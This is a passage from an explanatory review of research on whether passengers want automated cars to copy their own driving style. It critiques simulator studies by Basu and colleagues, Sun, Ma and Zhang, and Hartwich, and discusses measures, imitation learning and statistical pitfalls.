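# Do passengers want automated vehicles to drive the way they drive themselves?

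## The question and what is needed to follow it

Personalised automated driving means fitting the way an automated car drives (its speed, its following distance, how hard it brakes) to the person who rides in it. There is usually room for this because there are many safe ways to drive the same stretch of road. At present, users mostly choose from a few presets. According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), these are typically several following distances in the cruise control, or modes such as "Sport", "Normal" or "Eco". Many researchers would like finer adjustment, and the usual plan is to have the car copy how its user drives.

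The plan assumes that a cautious driver wants a cautious car and a fast driver a fast one. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, stated this assumption explicitly, tested it in a driving simulator, and found that people tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, call it the field's "dominant presumption" and say it is seldom stated. It is still in use. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, take for granted that people would expect an automated car to drive much as they do, and *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) presents a dataset and a training method for cars that imitate individual drivers.

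There is fairly little research on the assumption. Haselberger and colleagues list twenty earlier studies of driving-style preferences in automated cars. The oldest is from 2016, and most had fewer than fifty participants. To test the assumption directly, researchers record how people drive, then take them for automated rides in various styles and ask which they like. Many of these researchers, though not all, have found that people want the car to drive more cautiously than they do themselves.

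There are still decent reasons to start from the user's own driving. A car with the sensors for automated driving can log its owner's speed, gaps and braking on every manual trip, so data are plentiful and the owner never has to answer a question. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* argues that tuning a vehicle's many parameters by hand is slow and tends to generalise poorly, whereas people can show their preferences by driving, without turning them into numbers. *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (2026) ties acceptance of driver assistance to how closely the machine's behaviour fits the driver's internal expectations, and Liu and colleagues argue that a car which behaves very differently from a human driver loses the user's trust and provokes takeovers. Basu and colleagues point to back-seat driving, which suggests that passengers want the driver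 to do what they would do.

None of this quite addresses the assumption. People may expect a car to drive differently from the way they drive themselves. Someone who speeds when alone, for example, may tell other drivers to slow down. The usual way of evaluating these systems would not reveal this mismatch either. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) points out that builders of personal driver models commonly measure how well the model reproduces the recorded driving, but not whether the person is happier with the ride.

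### Driving style and how researchers measure it

Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues (2015), in *A review of research on driving styles and road safety*, reviewed about a hundred works and found nine definitions of driving style. They define it themselves as a habitual way of driving that is characteristic of a driver or group of drivers. Because a style must be habitual, it includes braking late at every junction but not braking hard once because a child runs into the road, which is driving behaviour. Several of the older definitions also require that the driver chooses the style deliberately. Sagberg and colleagues drop that condition, since much of what people do at the wheel is automatic, and they allow one driver to have several styles for different conditions. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) still notes the lack of a standard definition.

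To quantify driving habits, Sagberg and colleagues distinguish between a measure, which is a raw signal such as the gap to the car ahead, and an indicator, which is a statistic computed from it, such as the share of driving time with a gap below some threshold. A high share would count as tailgating. Researchers call the combination of tailgating, speeding and a few other habits an aggressive style.

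Studies often use four measures. The first is speed. The second is time headway, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by one's own speed, in seconds. At 90 km/h a car covers 25 metres per second, so a gap of 25 metres is a headway of 1.0 s and 50 metres is 2.0 s. Headways from different studies are not always exactly comparable, because researchers differ on where the gap begins. Basu and colleagues, for instance, measured from the middle of the car.

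Lateral acceleration is the sideways acceleration in a curve. It equals the square of the speed divided by the radius of the curve, so it rises proportionally faster than speed. In a curve with a radius of 100 metres, it is 2.25 m/s² at 54 km/h and 4.0 m/s² at 72 km/h. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and researchers use it to measure smoothness. A car that takes half a second to reach a braking deceleration of 3 m/s² has an average jerk of 6 m/s³ over that time. If it takes two seconds, the average is 1.5 m/s³. Jerk is an ambiguous sign of driving style. Sagberg and colleagues note that jerky driving can come from aggression, hurry or inattention, or from a habit of handling the pedals that has no particular motive.

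Most studies arrange these measures on a single scale from defensive (larger gaps, lower speeds and earlier braking) to aggressive (the reverse, with no hostility implied). A single scale is convenient but loses information, because someone who drives fast and keeps long gaps has no obvious place on it. Some researchers avoid this problem with a replay, an automated ride that reproduces a recorded human drive. They usually don't tell the passenger whose drive it was. Haselberger and colleagues observe that a replay includes every aspect of a person's style at once. However, researchers cannot easily alter a recorded trajectory, so they have trouble working out which aspect the passenger liked or disliked.

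The same person can have three different styles in these studies:

- **Own style** is how a person drives, as recorded and measured at the wheel.
- **Believed own style** is the style a person says or thinks is theirs.
- **Preferred style** is the one a person chooses or rates highest as a passenger.

A developer who copies recordings of people's driving needs their own style to match the style they prefer in an automated vehicle. Asking people whether they would like a car that drives the way they do cannot settle whether the two match, because they will answer based on how they believe they drive. If people do much of their driving without conscious thought, they may not be able to describe it accurately. Haselberger and colleagues also warn that questionnaires about driving, although reasonably reliable, can draw socially desirable answers.

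### From driver to supervisor to passenger

The person in the car can have very different jobs, depending on the automation. The usual reference, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Each level describes the feature in use at the moment, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip.

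For questions of driving style, the important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person must watch constantly and intervene when needed. According to a chart in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the public-education campaign PAVE, this person is still driving, even with feet off the pedals. At Level 3 the person is not driving while the feature is on and may do other things, but must take over when the car requests it. At Levels 4 and 5 the car makes no such requests, and the person is a passenger.

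Whether people supervise the car or only ride in it probably affects which driving style they want. A supervisor has to judge, at each approach to a queue, whether the car is about to brake or has missed the queue, and that should be easier if the car brakes about where the supervisor would. A passenger reading a book doesn't have to make that judgement, but also can't step in quickly. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, expected Level 3 users to prefer a more defensive style than their own because they have less control and cannot easily predict what the car will do next. Results from supervisors may therefore not hold for people who are only riding, and vice versa.

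### Ways of teaching a car a style

A **demonstration** is driving data that a person supplies for a system to learn from. Demonstrations are useful when people can do something more easily than they can specify it. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, and merging well into dense traffic is similar. Demonstrations usually come from everyday driving, but an engineer can also ask people to drive the way they would like the car to drive, which may produce different data.

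**Imitation learning** is training a system to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the system receives pairs of situations and actions, such as a given gap and speed paired with how hard the driver braked, and learns to predict the action from the situation. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) traces the method back to ALVINN, an early system that used a small neural network to follow a lane. The method's main technical weakness is that a model with a low error on the recordings can still drive badly in situations the demonstrations did not cover.

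**Inverse reinforcement learning** uses demonstrations to infer the objective the driver seems to pursue, such as how much extra time the driver will accept for a longer gap or a gentler curve. The system then works out the driving that best serves this objective. Many authors class the method as a branch of imitation learning. In principle, it copes better with new situations than copying the driver's actions does, because a trade-off can carry over to a road the driver never showed. But the inferred trade-off is still the one the person made at the wheel. If people weigh time against caution differently as passengers, even a perfectly inferred objective will be wrong for them, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

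**Preference elicitation** means learning what a person wants from choices, ratings, settings or corrections, without relying on how the person drives. It therefore does not need to assume that people want their own style. The car might offer two rides and ask which was better, then use a statistical model to turn many such answers into a score for any ride. Or it might treat a tap on the accelerator as a sign that the ride is too slow. However, each answer takes some of the user's time, and people can only judge rides they have had. Elicitation can also be combined with imitation. Liu and colleagues assume that people want their own style and train their system by imitation, but then give the user a slider for aggressiveness. A user who prefers a different style from their own can move the slider, and the system will adjust.

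### Offset, slope and remainder

"Do people want their own style?" sounds like a yes-or-no question, but the answer has several parts, and a simple equation keeps them apart. For any one measure, say time headway, each person's preferred value can be written as

preferred = offset + slope × own + individual remainder

The slope is the degree to which differences between drivers carry over to their preferences. With a slope of 1, two people whose own headways differ by half a second also prefer headways half a second apart. With a slope of 0, a developer can't use how someone drives to predict what that person wants. The offset is the constant in the line. The remainder is the difference between a person's actual preference and the one the line predicts. Pure copying is right when the offset is 0, the slope is 1 and the remainders are negligible.

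An invented example shows why the parts matter. Three drivers keep headways of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 s. Here are three sets of preferences they might have as passengers, purely as an illustration:

| Own headway | Preferred, if the shift is constant | Preferred, if taste is shared | Preferred, if taste is individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 1.8 s |
| 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |
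| 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 2.0 s | 1.8 s |
| **Average difference** | **+0.5 s** | **+0.5 s** | **+0.5 s** |
| **Offset and slope of the fitted line** | **0.5 s and 1** | **2.0 s and 0** | **2.0 s and 0** |

In every column, the drivers want, on average, half a second more than they keep themselves. A developer ought to build something different for each of the three groups, but a researcher who reported only this average would describe them all as preferring a more defensive car.

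With a constant shift, the developer should copy each driver and add half a second. Recordings of manual driving are then almost as useful as the assumption implies, because they need only one correction, which is the same for everybody. With a shared taste, a single default of 2.0 s suits all three people, and personal recordings add nothing. Copying each driver and adding half a second would give the closest follower 1.5 s and the most cautious driver 2.5 s, when both want 2.0 s. With individual tastes, neither method works well. The default is off by 0.2 to 0.4 s, copying plus half a second is off by 0.3 to 0.7 s, and the developer can get it right only by asking each person.

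The line alone does not separate shared from individual taste, because both columns give an offset of 2.0 s and a slope of 0 and differ only in their remainders. The offset is also not the average difference unless the slope is 1. In general, the average difference is the offset minus (1 − slope) times the average own value. For the shared taste, that is 2.0 − 1 × 1.5 = 0.5 s.

Real groups will probably fall in between. With a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 1.25 s, the same three drivers would want gaps of 1.75, 2.0 and 2.25 s, again half a second more on average. The closest follower would want 0.75 s more than they leave now and the most cautious driver only 0.25 s more, so a developer would do best to move each driver's recorded gap part of the way towards a common value. The answer may also vary with the measure. For example, people could want their own speed on a motorway but a gentler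 line than their own through curves.

To estimate these quantities, researchers need each participant's own driving value and preferred value as a passenger, not just averages, and a wide enough range of drivers to fit a line. If a short or unusual drive misrepresents someone's habits, the error in own style flattens the fitted slope and makes recordings of their driving look less useful than they are. A slightly careless rating leaves a remainder that looks just like individual taste. Researchers can tell the two apart by having the same person rate the same rides again on another day.

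## The 2017 simulator study that challenged the assumption

Basu and colleagues recruited fifteen students for their simulator study and presented the results at the 2017 conference on human-robot interaction (HRI). They expected the driving style people prefer as passengers to differ from their own, because riding is a different experience from driving. Horswill and McKenna had already found that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control.

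Participants sat at a table with a gaming steering wheel and pedals and watched the road on a classroom projection screen. The simulator didn't move, so they could see a hard stop but not feel it. After five to ten minutes of practice, each participant spent 15 to 20 minutes driving a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway, turning at traffic lights and parking along a kerb. The researchers asked people to drive as they would on real roads and to treat speed limits as they usually do. They avoided the phrase "driving style" throughout so as not to reveal what they were testing.

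At a later date the same people came back as passengers. They rode through six of the 14 tasks, which the researchers had combined into four:

1. On the expressway, the car ahead slows down, so the automated car changes lanes and then merges back to the right.
2. The car ahead is slow again, but another car is approaching fast in the lane the automated car has to enter. Afterwards it merges back into a steady stream of traffic.
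3. In the city, the automated car stops at a traffic light and then turns left on green.
4. The automated car turns right at a green light without stopping.

Participants went through each task in four cars, in random order. One car replayed their own drive from the first session, and another replayed a different participant's drive as a distractor. The other two, one aggressive and one defensive, were the same for everybody and also replayed recordings of a human driver.

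After the four rides, participants rated each car on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, how much they would like it for everyday use, and how similar it was to their own driving. Basu and colleagues treated the car with the highest everyday-use rating as the participant's preferred style, and the car with the highest similarity rating as the style the participant believed was their own. When several cars tied as the favourite, each counted as a separate data point.

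### Disguising and scoring the drives

The comparison only works if people don't recognise their own drive from irrelevant details. In pilot runs, some participants recognised theirs from the jitter caused by the simulator's overly sensitive steering and insufficiently sensitive brake. One pilot participant remembered stopping at an intersection after pressing the tight brake too early, and then saw the replayed car do the same.

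The researchers therefore adjusted the steering and the brake. They kept the route and the traffic situations but changed the scenery, the other cars and the order of the tasks. They also smoothed the expressway recordings with a filter that reduced the car's sideways wobble. In the one example they show, the variance of the sideways position fell by 15%. The filter did not change the braking or the gaps to other cars, and the researchers did not use it on the city tasks.

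To compare the drives, the researchers computed a defensiveness score from measurements specific to each task. For the expressway tasks, they used the average distance and time headway to the car ahead, the same two quantities during the lane change, and, in task 1 only, the gap to the car behind when merging back. For the left turn in task 3, they used five measurements: how far from the intersection the driver began to brake, that distance divided by the speed just before braking, the average speed over the last 20 metres, the speed at the intersection, and the top speed in the turn. For task 4, they used only the last two.

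These measurements come in different units, so the researchers normalised each one across participants. They describe the scores in standard deviations, which suggests the usual method of subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, though they don't give the formula. If the group's average headway were 1.8 s with a standard deviation of 0.5 s, a driver who kept 2.3 s would score +1 for headway. For speeds the sign is reversed, because slower counts as more defensive. A person's score on a task is the average over its measurements, and the aggregate score is the average over the four tasks. Thirteen of the fifteen participants had an aggregate score between those of the aggressive and the defensive car. The other two were more defensive than the defensive car, one of them only slightly.

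This average counts following distance roughly twice, because distance and time headway are nearly the same measurement. It leaves out jerk and speed on open stretches of expressway. A few participants mentioned aspects of the driving that the score doesn't include. The score also can't be converted back into seconds or metres, so a developer couldn't use the results to work out how much caution to add to someone's recorded driving.

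### Which rides people preferred

Nine of the fifteen students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks. Someone who preferred their own style on the other three would still count among the nine. The other six rated a replay of their own driving at least as high as any other car on all four tasks. A passenger choosing one of four cars at random on each task would choose their own all four times in one of 256 cases.

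Basu and colleagues compared the scores for each person's preferred style and own style, and found that the preferred styles were significantly more defensive (t = −2.58, p = .0121). The average shift was moderate, at about a third of a standard deviation of the individual differences (the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of data points, which was about 61). When each task was analyzed separately, the shift was significant only for tasks 2 and 3. On task 1, people on average preferred a slightly more aggressive style than their own.

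A shift like this could come from the set of cars on offer more than from taste. If the defensive car were extreme and the aggressive car mild, for example, raters who picked cars at random would seem to want more defensive driving. The published scores of the two reference cars allow a rough check, if we assume that the participants' own driving averages zero on each task. The replays of their own driving and the distractors then also average zero, so only the reference cars can move the expected score of a random choice away from zero. For task 1, that expected score is (−0.768 − 0.222 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about −0.25.

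| Task | Aggressive car | Defensive car | Expected from random choice | Shift from own to preferred style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lane change and merge back | −0.77 | −0.22 | −0.25 | Towards aggressive, not significant |
| 2. Lane change with fast traffic | −0.89 | +1.33 | +0.11 | Towards defensive, significant |
| 3. Stop and left turn | −1.82 | +0.77 | −0.26 | Towards defensive, significant |
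| 4. Right turn on green | −1.49 | +0.72 | −0.19 | Not significant |

Random choice would have produced an average shift of about −0.15 across the four tasks, slightly towards aggressive driving. Random choice alone therefore can't explain an overall shift towards defensive driving, and careless ratings would have tended to hide that shift. On task 2, where random choice gives +0.11, it may have contributed a little to the defensive shift.

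The assumption may not hold exactly for each task. The researchers normalised each measurement "irrespective of the task", so they may have pooled tasks 1 and 2, which share four measurements. Participants could then have averaged above zero on one task and below zero on the other. If their average on a task is m, random choice shifts the score by the figure in the table minus m/2. These deviations should roughly cancel across tasks, so the overall figure is more reliable than any single row.

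The table also helps explain the odd result on task 1. The supposedly defensive car scored below the average participant and left a smaller gap than the aggressive car when merging back. Basu and colleagues note that several participants were more defensive than any of the other cars and still preferred the defensive one, so their choice counted as a preference for more aggressive driving. Task 1 is therefore weak evidence against the general tendency, because people who wanted extra caution could hardly choose it.

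It is also a reason to doubt another of the study's conclusions. The size of the shift differed significantly between tasks (p = .0101), and Basu and colleagues infer that people's preferences change with the driving context. They may well be right, but an average driver who chose the defensive car every time would show a shift of −0.2 on task 1, +1.3 on task 2 and about +0.7 on the other two, with no change in taste. At least part of the difference between tasks could therefore come from where the reference cars happened to lie on the scale.

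### Sixty ratings from fifteen people

The p-values have a separate problem because Basu and colleagues analysed each preference as if it had come from a different person, although each participant supplied up to four, or a few more with ties. Their main test has 60 degrees of freedom, whereas one value from each of 15 people would leave 14. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe treating repeated data this way as widespread and often a source of wrong results. Someone who likes gentle rides on one task will probably like them on the next, so a fourth rating from the same person adds less information than a rating from somebody new. For example, the six participants who stayed with their own replay together supplied at least 24 differences of exactly zero.

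How much this matters depends on how similar each person's ratings are to one another. A common approximation is the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which appears in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*. Here n would be the number of ratings per person and ρ the correlation between ratings from the same person. The variance of the average is multiplied by this factor, and the standard error by its square root.

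With four ratings and a ρ of 0.1, the standard error grows by 14% and t shrinks from 2.58 to about 2.26, which is still significant with 14 degrees of freedom (p = .04). With a ρ of 0.5, t is about 1.6 and p is about .13. The result is no longer significant once ρ exceeds roughly 0.15, which is not a high correlation for four ratings by one person. Basu and colleagues don't report ρ.

Their test also has a flaw that works in the other direction: it pools four tasks with different average shifts, which adds noise that a better analysis could remove. The simplest fix would be to average each person's differences and test the fifteen averages. Nobody can say how that would turn out without the individual data, but p = .0121 is probably too low.

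### What the four cars could reveal

Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they learned only which of a few options people thought was best, not which style they wanted. The recorded shift could therefore be too small or too large. For a driver who scores 0 on task 2 and would ideally like +0.5, the nearest options, leaving the distractor aside, are their own replay at 0 and the defensive car at +1.3. The replay is closer, so the study would record no shift. If the same driver would ideally like +0.8, the defensive car is closer, and the study would record a shift of 1.3. The average over many such people might be about right, but the individual values needed to fit a slope would not be.

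Everyone who chose the defensive car on a given task chose the same recorded drive, and they may have liked something about it other than its caution. Basu and colleagues don't say how practised its driver was. The participants had only five to ten minutes to get used to the controls, and many complained afterwards about the steering or the brake. If that driver knew the simulator well, the defensive car was better driven than the participants' replays as well as more cautious. This might matter most on task 3, a stop at a traffic light and one of the two tasks with a significant shift, because nobody had smoothed the braking in the replays.

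A stronger design would make each person's own recorded drive more cautious by known amounts while keeping skill and everything else the same, although these recordings are hard to alter.

The effect of the simulator's lack of motion is harder to judge. Basu and colleagues warn that it may limit people's sense of speed. Passengers couldn't feel the aggressive car brake and corner, so they may have minded it less than they would on a road. In that case, the preference for defensive driving would be larger in a real car. But the participants also felt no motion when they drove, which may have made their recorded style more aggressive than their usual one. If so, the style they preferred would be closer to their usual driving than the study suggests.

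### Believing a ride is one's own

On each task, between 80 and 93% of participants preferred the car they had rated as most similar to their own driving. The defensiveness scores of the style participants believed was their own and the style they preferred correlated at r = .86. Yet 46 to 67% of participants on each task failed to identify the replay of their own driving, and the style they believed was theirs correlated with their actual style at only r = .40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they *think* they drive, rather than the way they actually do. Haselberger and colleagues later interpreted their own results in the same way.

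People probably know their own driving style better than the first half of this suggests. The researchers describe .40 as little correlation, but if the 58 data points were as independent as their other tests assume, it would be clearly different from zero (p ≈ .002). With fifteen independent points, it would not be (p ≈ .14), and we could conclude little from the data about how well people know their own style. The identification rates are also mixed evidence. Guessing among four cars would give 25% correct answers, or somewhat more if people could name several. The participants got between 33 and 54% right. The best result, eight out of fifteen, would be unusual for guessing, but the worst, five out of fifteen, would not.

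The researchers compared these beliefs with a single drive in a simulator. When they asked how similar it was to everyday driving, on a scale from −3 to +3, the most common answer was +1. One passenger said of their own replay on task 1 that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". Basu and colleagues find this ironic, since the person had left exactly that much room. But the passenger may usually leave less room on real roads, and the recorded drive may have been the exception. Two others made similar comments about their own lane changes.

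The .40 correlation also pools four tasks from each person, so it isn't clear what kind of knowledge it measures. It could mean that cautious drivers know they are more cautious than other people, or that everyone knows they are more cautious in some situations than in others. Bakdash and Marusich show with invented data that these relationships can differ widely, with a correlation of .96 within individuals and .13 between the individuals' averages. Differences between people matter most for personalising a car, and a pooled correlation doesn't isolate them.

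The .86 correlation is statistically more reliable. Even if it came from only fifteen independent points, its 95% confidence interval would run from about .62 to .95. But it is hard to interpret, because participants rated similarity and preference in the same interview, after the same rides. They may have had an idea of how they drive and preferred the car that matched it. Equally, because most people would rather think of themselves as good drivers, they may have enjoyed a ride and concluded that it must be like their own driving.

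Research on how people recognise their own faces offers a parallel. According to Scientific American's *Think You're Good-Looking?*, Epley and Whitchurch photographed students and asked them, two to four weeks later, to find their real face among eleven images. The researchers had blended the other images to varying degrees with a very attractive face or with unattractive ones. Participants were more likely to pick an attractive blend than the real photograph. This makes it plausible that people would say a ride was their own driving because it was pleasant. It doesn't settle the matter, because the students may already have had a flattering view of their own looks before they chose.

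To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask people to describe their driving in detail before any ride and see whether the description predicts the car they choose. Or they could tell passengers, truthfully or not, whose driving they are about to experience. If people want the style they believe is their own, the label should change how much they like the ride. Basu and colleagues collected a crude self-description in their screening form, where participants rated themselves from 1 (conservative) to 7 (adventurous). The average was 3.6, most people put themselves near the middle, and only one considered himself conservative. On tasks 2 and 3, however, several participants later identified with a more defensive style than their own, regardless of how they actually drove. This is only weak evidence that the rides shaped their beliefs, because being "conservative" in general differs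 from being "defensive" at a particular junction. Basu and colleagues don't report whether the self-ratings predicted anyone's choice.

Which explanation is correct matters in practice. If people have a stable belief about how they drive and want a car to match it, a manufacturer could ask about that belief when delivering the car and come close to a suitable style. If they form the belief because they liked a ride, asking won't help until they have ridden in the car, and by then it would be simpler to ask what they liked. Basu and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that people will readily accept a car that drives in their preferred style because they will believe the style is their own. That conclusion fits both explanations.

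Basu and colleagues do not report the correlation between people's actual and preferred styles, which matters most for deciding whether to copy their driving. The correlations they do report constrain it only loosely. If believed and preferred style correlate at .86, and believed and actual style at .40, the correlation between actual and preferred style could be anywhere from about −.12 to .81. It would be about .34 if people's own driving affected their preference only through what they believe about it. Recordings of manual driving could therefore be anything from a good guide to preferences to no guide at all.

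### The case against demonstrations

Basu and colleagues conclude from these results that cars need to learn how users want to be driven. They caution that recordings of users' own driving may not be enough, because "people can drive like they do, not like they want to be driven". They don't take this as an argument against personalisation, since participants differed in what they preferred.

The study supports the first part of that warning better than the second. Some participants preferred a style other than their own, so their everyday driving was a poor demonstration of what they wanted. But the researchers didn't test whether people can demonstrate the style they want, because they only asked participants to drive as usual. In the 2017 paper, they write only that users "might not be able to" demonstrate it. In her 2019 dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human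 Guidance*, Basu goes further and lists as one of the study's findings that people cannot demonstrate their true preference. She also calls the study a preliminary proof of concept, which seems a fairer description, given that it involved fifteen students and four cars.

The methods developed later in the dissertation learn from people's choices between rides and use no demonstrations. In the 2017 paper, Basu and colleagues had hoped to combine demonstrations with other kinds of guidance from the user, and to learn how far, and in which direction, a person's preferred style differs from the way they drive.

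## Simulator studies in which people's own style did well

Several simulator studies seem to contradict Basu and colleagues, because people in them trusted or liked an automated car more when it drove roughly as they do. How far this supports copying people's own style depends on which alternatives the researchers offered. Suppose a driver keeps a headway of 1.5 s but prefers 2.0 s as a passenger. She will choose a replay of her own driving over a car that follows at 0.8 s, but she will choose a car that follows at 2.0 s over the replay. The first comparison seems to support copying and the second to refute it, even though her preference is the same in both.

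A high average rating for people's own style also doesn't show whether people who drive more aggressively want more aggressive automated driving, because a group of gentle drivers who all happen to like gentle driving would produce the same rating.

### One standard car, or two

A 2020 simulator study by Sun and colleagues compared a personalised automated car with only one alternative, a standard car that was the same for everybody. Trende, Krefting and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of Graphical User Interfaces for Online Driving Style Customization*, cite the study as evidence that people rate both trust and comfort higher when a car's style is personalised. The 36 participants drove a short simulated route by hand and then rode along it in both automated cars. The personalised car took its speed, acceleration and reactions to certain events from the participant's own drive. The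 standard car, which ten traffic police officers had helped to specify, normally drove at 40 km/h on a road with a limit of 50 km/h and never accelerated at more than 0.1 g.

Average trust was 4.32 for the personalised car and 3.88 for the standard one on a scale from 1 to 7 (p = .045). Comfort was 5.0 for the personalised car and 4.6 for the standard one on a six-point scale, but the difference was not significant. Both cars were significantly more comfortable than driving by hand, which may explain the claim about comfort.

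Participants complained that the standard car was inflexible and didn't react when other road users wanted to change lanes, so they may have trusted it less because it drove worse, regardless of its style. A third car that drove like another participant would have helped show whether people's own style mattered. If they had trusted it as much as the car that drove like them, they would have been responding to human-like driving in general, and a manufacturer wouldn't need recordings of each owner. The result is also only an average, so it isn't evidence about the slope.

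Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, did compare different kinds of drivers. They used a questionnaire about aggressive driving to select 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers, and assigned half of each group to an aggressive automated car and half to a defensive one. The aggressive car averaged 84 km/h where the limit was 72 km/h, and it slowed for junctions about twice as hard as the defensive car, which averaged 72 km/h. Participants had to watch the road and could take over at the push of a button. These are the average ratings, on scales from 0 to 8, and the average number of takeovers:

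| | Aggressive drivers, aggressive car | Aggressive drivers, defensive car | Defensive drivers, aggressive car | Defensive drivers, defensive car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 6.38 | 5.50 | 4.13 | 6.00 |
| Comfort | 6.50 | 5.75 | 4.00 | 6.63 |
| Feeling of safety | 5.88 | 5.88 | 3.88 | 7.00 |
| Takeovers | 2.00 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The effect of the car's style depended significantly on the driver's type in every row, and also for trust and acceptance. This bears on the slope, because people who described their driving differently reacted differently to the same two cars. *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust*, a survey of 204 people by Chen, Huang and Zhang, likewise found that the effect of a car's style on trust depended on the driver's style.

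Most of the effect in Ma and Zhang's study comes from the defensive drivers, who felt much safer and more comfortable in the defensive car. The aggressive drivers preferred the aggressive car by 0.88 points, with a standard error of about 1.0, so their preference could easily be due to chance. A manufacturer who could build only one of these cars would do better with the defensive one, because the aggressive drivers would lose less than a point of comfort in it, while the defensive drivers would lose 2.6 points in the aggressive car.

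It is unclear how strongly the driving style people like in an automated car is linked to their own. Ma and Zhang left out the 27 moderate drivers among the 89 people who completed the questionnaire, so the link probably looks stronger than it would among drivers in general. Each participant rode in only one car, and nobody rode in a car that copied their own driving. An aggressive driver might have most liked a style between those of the two cars. The questionnaire also measured how people believe they drive. Participants also drove the simulator by hand, but Ma and Zhang did not use those recordings to classify them.

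### Other people's drives

Comparing a person's own driving with someone else's on the same road is fairer than comparing it with a simple controller. Hartwich (2017), in *Supporting Older Drivers Through Emerging In-Vehicle Technologies*, reports an experiment that did this, which she worked on with Beggiato and Krems. Twenty younger drivers (aged 25 to 35) and twenty older ones (65 to 84) drove a 7.5 km route of rural road and motorway in a simulator that didn't move, then immediately rode through a replay of their own drive. About six weeks later they returned for three more automated rides in random order, one replaying their own drive and two replaying other participants' drives. They pressed a handset whenever they felt tense during a ride, and rated their comfort, enjoyment and acceptance after it.

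Younger drivers rated their own style higher for comfort, enjoyment and acceptance, and pressed the handset less with it. Older drivers showed the opposite pattern on all four measures. The difference between the age groups was significant for each measure, with p-values from below .001 for enjoyment to .032 for the handset.

That doesn't establish that each age group, taken separately, had a preference. Because the groups are the same size, we can test each one using Hartwich's F-values. For enjoyment, the square roots of these values are 2.21 for the overall difference, which favoured other people's drives, and 3.91 for the difference between the age groups. Adding them and dividing by √2 gives t = 4.3, so the older drivers' preference for other people's drives is very clear. Subtracting them instead gives t = 1.2, so the younger drivers' preference for their own is not significant (p ≈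 .24). On each of the other three measures, the same calculation gives a significant preference in only one age group, but we can't tell which from the F-values alone.

#### Did older drivers want a faster car?

Hartwich also calculated how much faster or slower each ride was, on average, than the participant's own drive. Among older drivers, faster rides went with more enjoyment, the reverse of the usual direction (τ = .33, p < .001, where τ is a rank correlation between −1 and 1). Speed had no significant relationship with their comfort (τ = .11) or acceptance (τ = .06). Hartwich writes in her closing discussion that older drivers also found faster rides more comfortable, but these correlations don't support that.

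Her explanation is that older people drive more slowly to compensate for poorer eyesight or slower reactions, and enjoy riding in a car that doesn't need to. Several of them said in interviews that a faster car would annoy other drivers less. All participants said the car should stay within the speed limit.

Another possible explanation is the way Hartwich chose the drives. She took the unfamiliar rides from a pool of 16, after removing any in which the driver went slightly over the limit, drove unnecessarily slowly or missed the exit. She didn't screen people's own drives this way, except to replace those of three participants who had missed the exit. An older person who had driven hesitantly therefore compared that drive with two better ones, which were probably also faster. Hartwich acknowledges that the screening may have made the unfamiliar rides more comfortable. The same bias worked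 against younger drivers' own style, so their ratings may understate how much they liked it. But they had already experienced their own drive once, and may have felt at ease simply because they knew what was coming.

#### A shared taste could produce the same result

The younger drivers' preference for their own style doesn't establish a positive slope, because a single shared taste could explain both age groups' results. If everybody had preferred their own drive, no single style could have been best for all of them, since one person's own drive was another person's unfamiliar drive. But the older drivers didn't prefer theirs. Suppose everyone, young or old, liked the way the younger participants drove. As long as some of the 16 drives came from older people, younger drivers would on average prefer their own rides to the pool, and older drivers would prefer the pool to their own. Hartwich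 found this pattern, which a shared taste would produce even if a person's own driving had no influence on what they liked.

One result counts against this explanation. Younger drivers felt more tension the further a ride's speed profile was from their own (τ = .20, p = .037). If they had all wanted brisk driving, they should have been more relaxed in rides faster than their own, but they were slightly, though not significantly, more tense (τ = .15, p = .10). This suggests that similarity to their own driving mattered in itself. The evidence is modest because the correlations treat 60 rides by 20 people as independent, which probably makes the p-values too low.

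Hartwich suggests that one style might please most older drivers, and that fitting the car to each of them would not be worthwhile. She describes the support for copying younger drivers' own style as "at least rudimentary". She also cites a later test-track study by Scherer and colleagues in which younger people showed an even stronger preference for fast driving. That doesn't fit well with her own results, because the younger drivers' ratings in the simulator didn't depend significantly on whether a ride was faster or slower than their own driving.

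### Four typical ways to overtake

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) let people choose between their own style and four others. *Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016) and *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017) describe the same set-up and very probably the same experiment, so they should count as one study.

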